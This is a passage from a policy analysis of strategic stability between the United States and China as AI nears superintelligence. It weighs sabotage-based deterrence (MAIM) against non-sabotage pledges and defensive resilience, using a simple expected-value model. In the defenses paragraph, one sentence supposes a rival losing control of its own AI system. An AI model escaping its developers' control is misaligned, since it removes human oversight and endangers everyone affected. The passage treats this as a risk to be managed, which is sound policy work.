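These approaches can interfere with one another. MAIM requires a state to leave its data centers exposed to reassure a rival, so the state cannot also make them as safe as possible. Weapons that make retaliation believable may look like preparations for an attack. Mueller sees fewer conflicts with spare capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack, because neither gives a state much new power to harm its rival. Rewards work best if they continue only while both sides behave well.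 Such rewards could include joint AI development or technology exchanges, but they do not fully solve the commitment problem because a state that no longer needed its partner could end them.

Michael Mazarr, a colleague of Mueller's at RAND, proposes replacing the threat of sabotage with promises not to sabotage. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and, above all, prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there will be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest.

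If Mazarr is right about the pace, the promises should be easier to keep, because neither side would face a sudden choice between attacking and losing everything. METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic does not settle whether he is right. The proposal also has some internal tension, because if both countries invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each may think the other is racing.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put less weight on promises in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

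Better defenses could make a strike less likely by reducing the harm a state expects from its rival's program. In the earlier model with a choice of program size, halving that harm lowered the chance of a strike somewhat, even though the rival then ran its full program. Building defenses would help less if none worked against superintelligence, and it does little about a rival that loses control of its own system.

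Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, think that restraint without a threat behind it would break down. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". On this view, a promise not to attack would last only until one side fell far enough behind. They also argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want many of the capabilities that are meant to trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

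The cutoff model supports part of their case. If the target state were certain that nobody would attack it, stopping would be worth 0 and continuing 60, so an assurance alone would not make it stop. But the model leaves out the danger that the program poses to the target itself. Suppose the program had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in which the target lost 1,500. Continuing would then be worth −18 even without a threat, so the target would do better to stop. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that racing is against a country's own interests even if it would probably win. A government that accepted this argument could slow down without giving in to anyone, though its rival would still want to check that it had slowed down.
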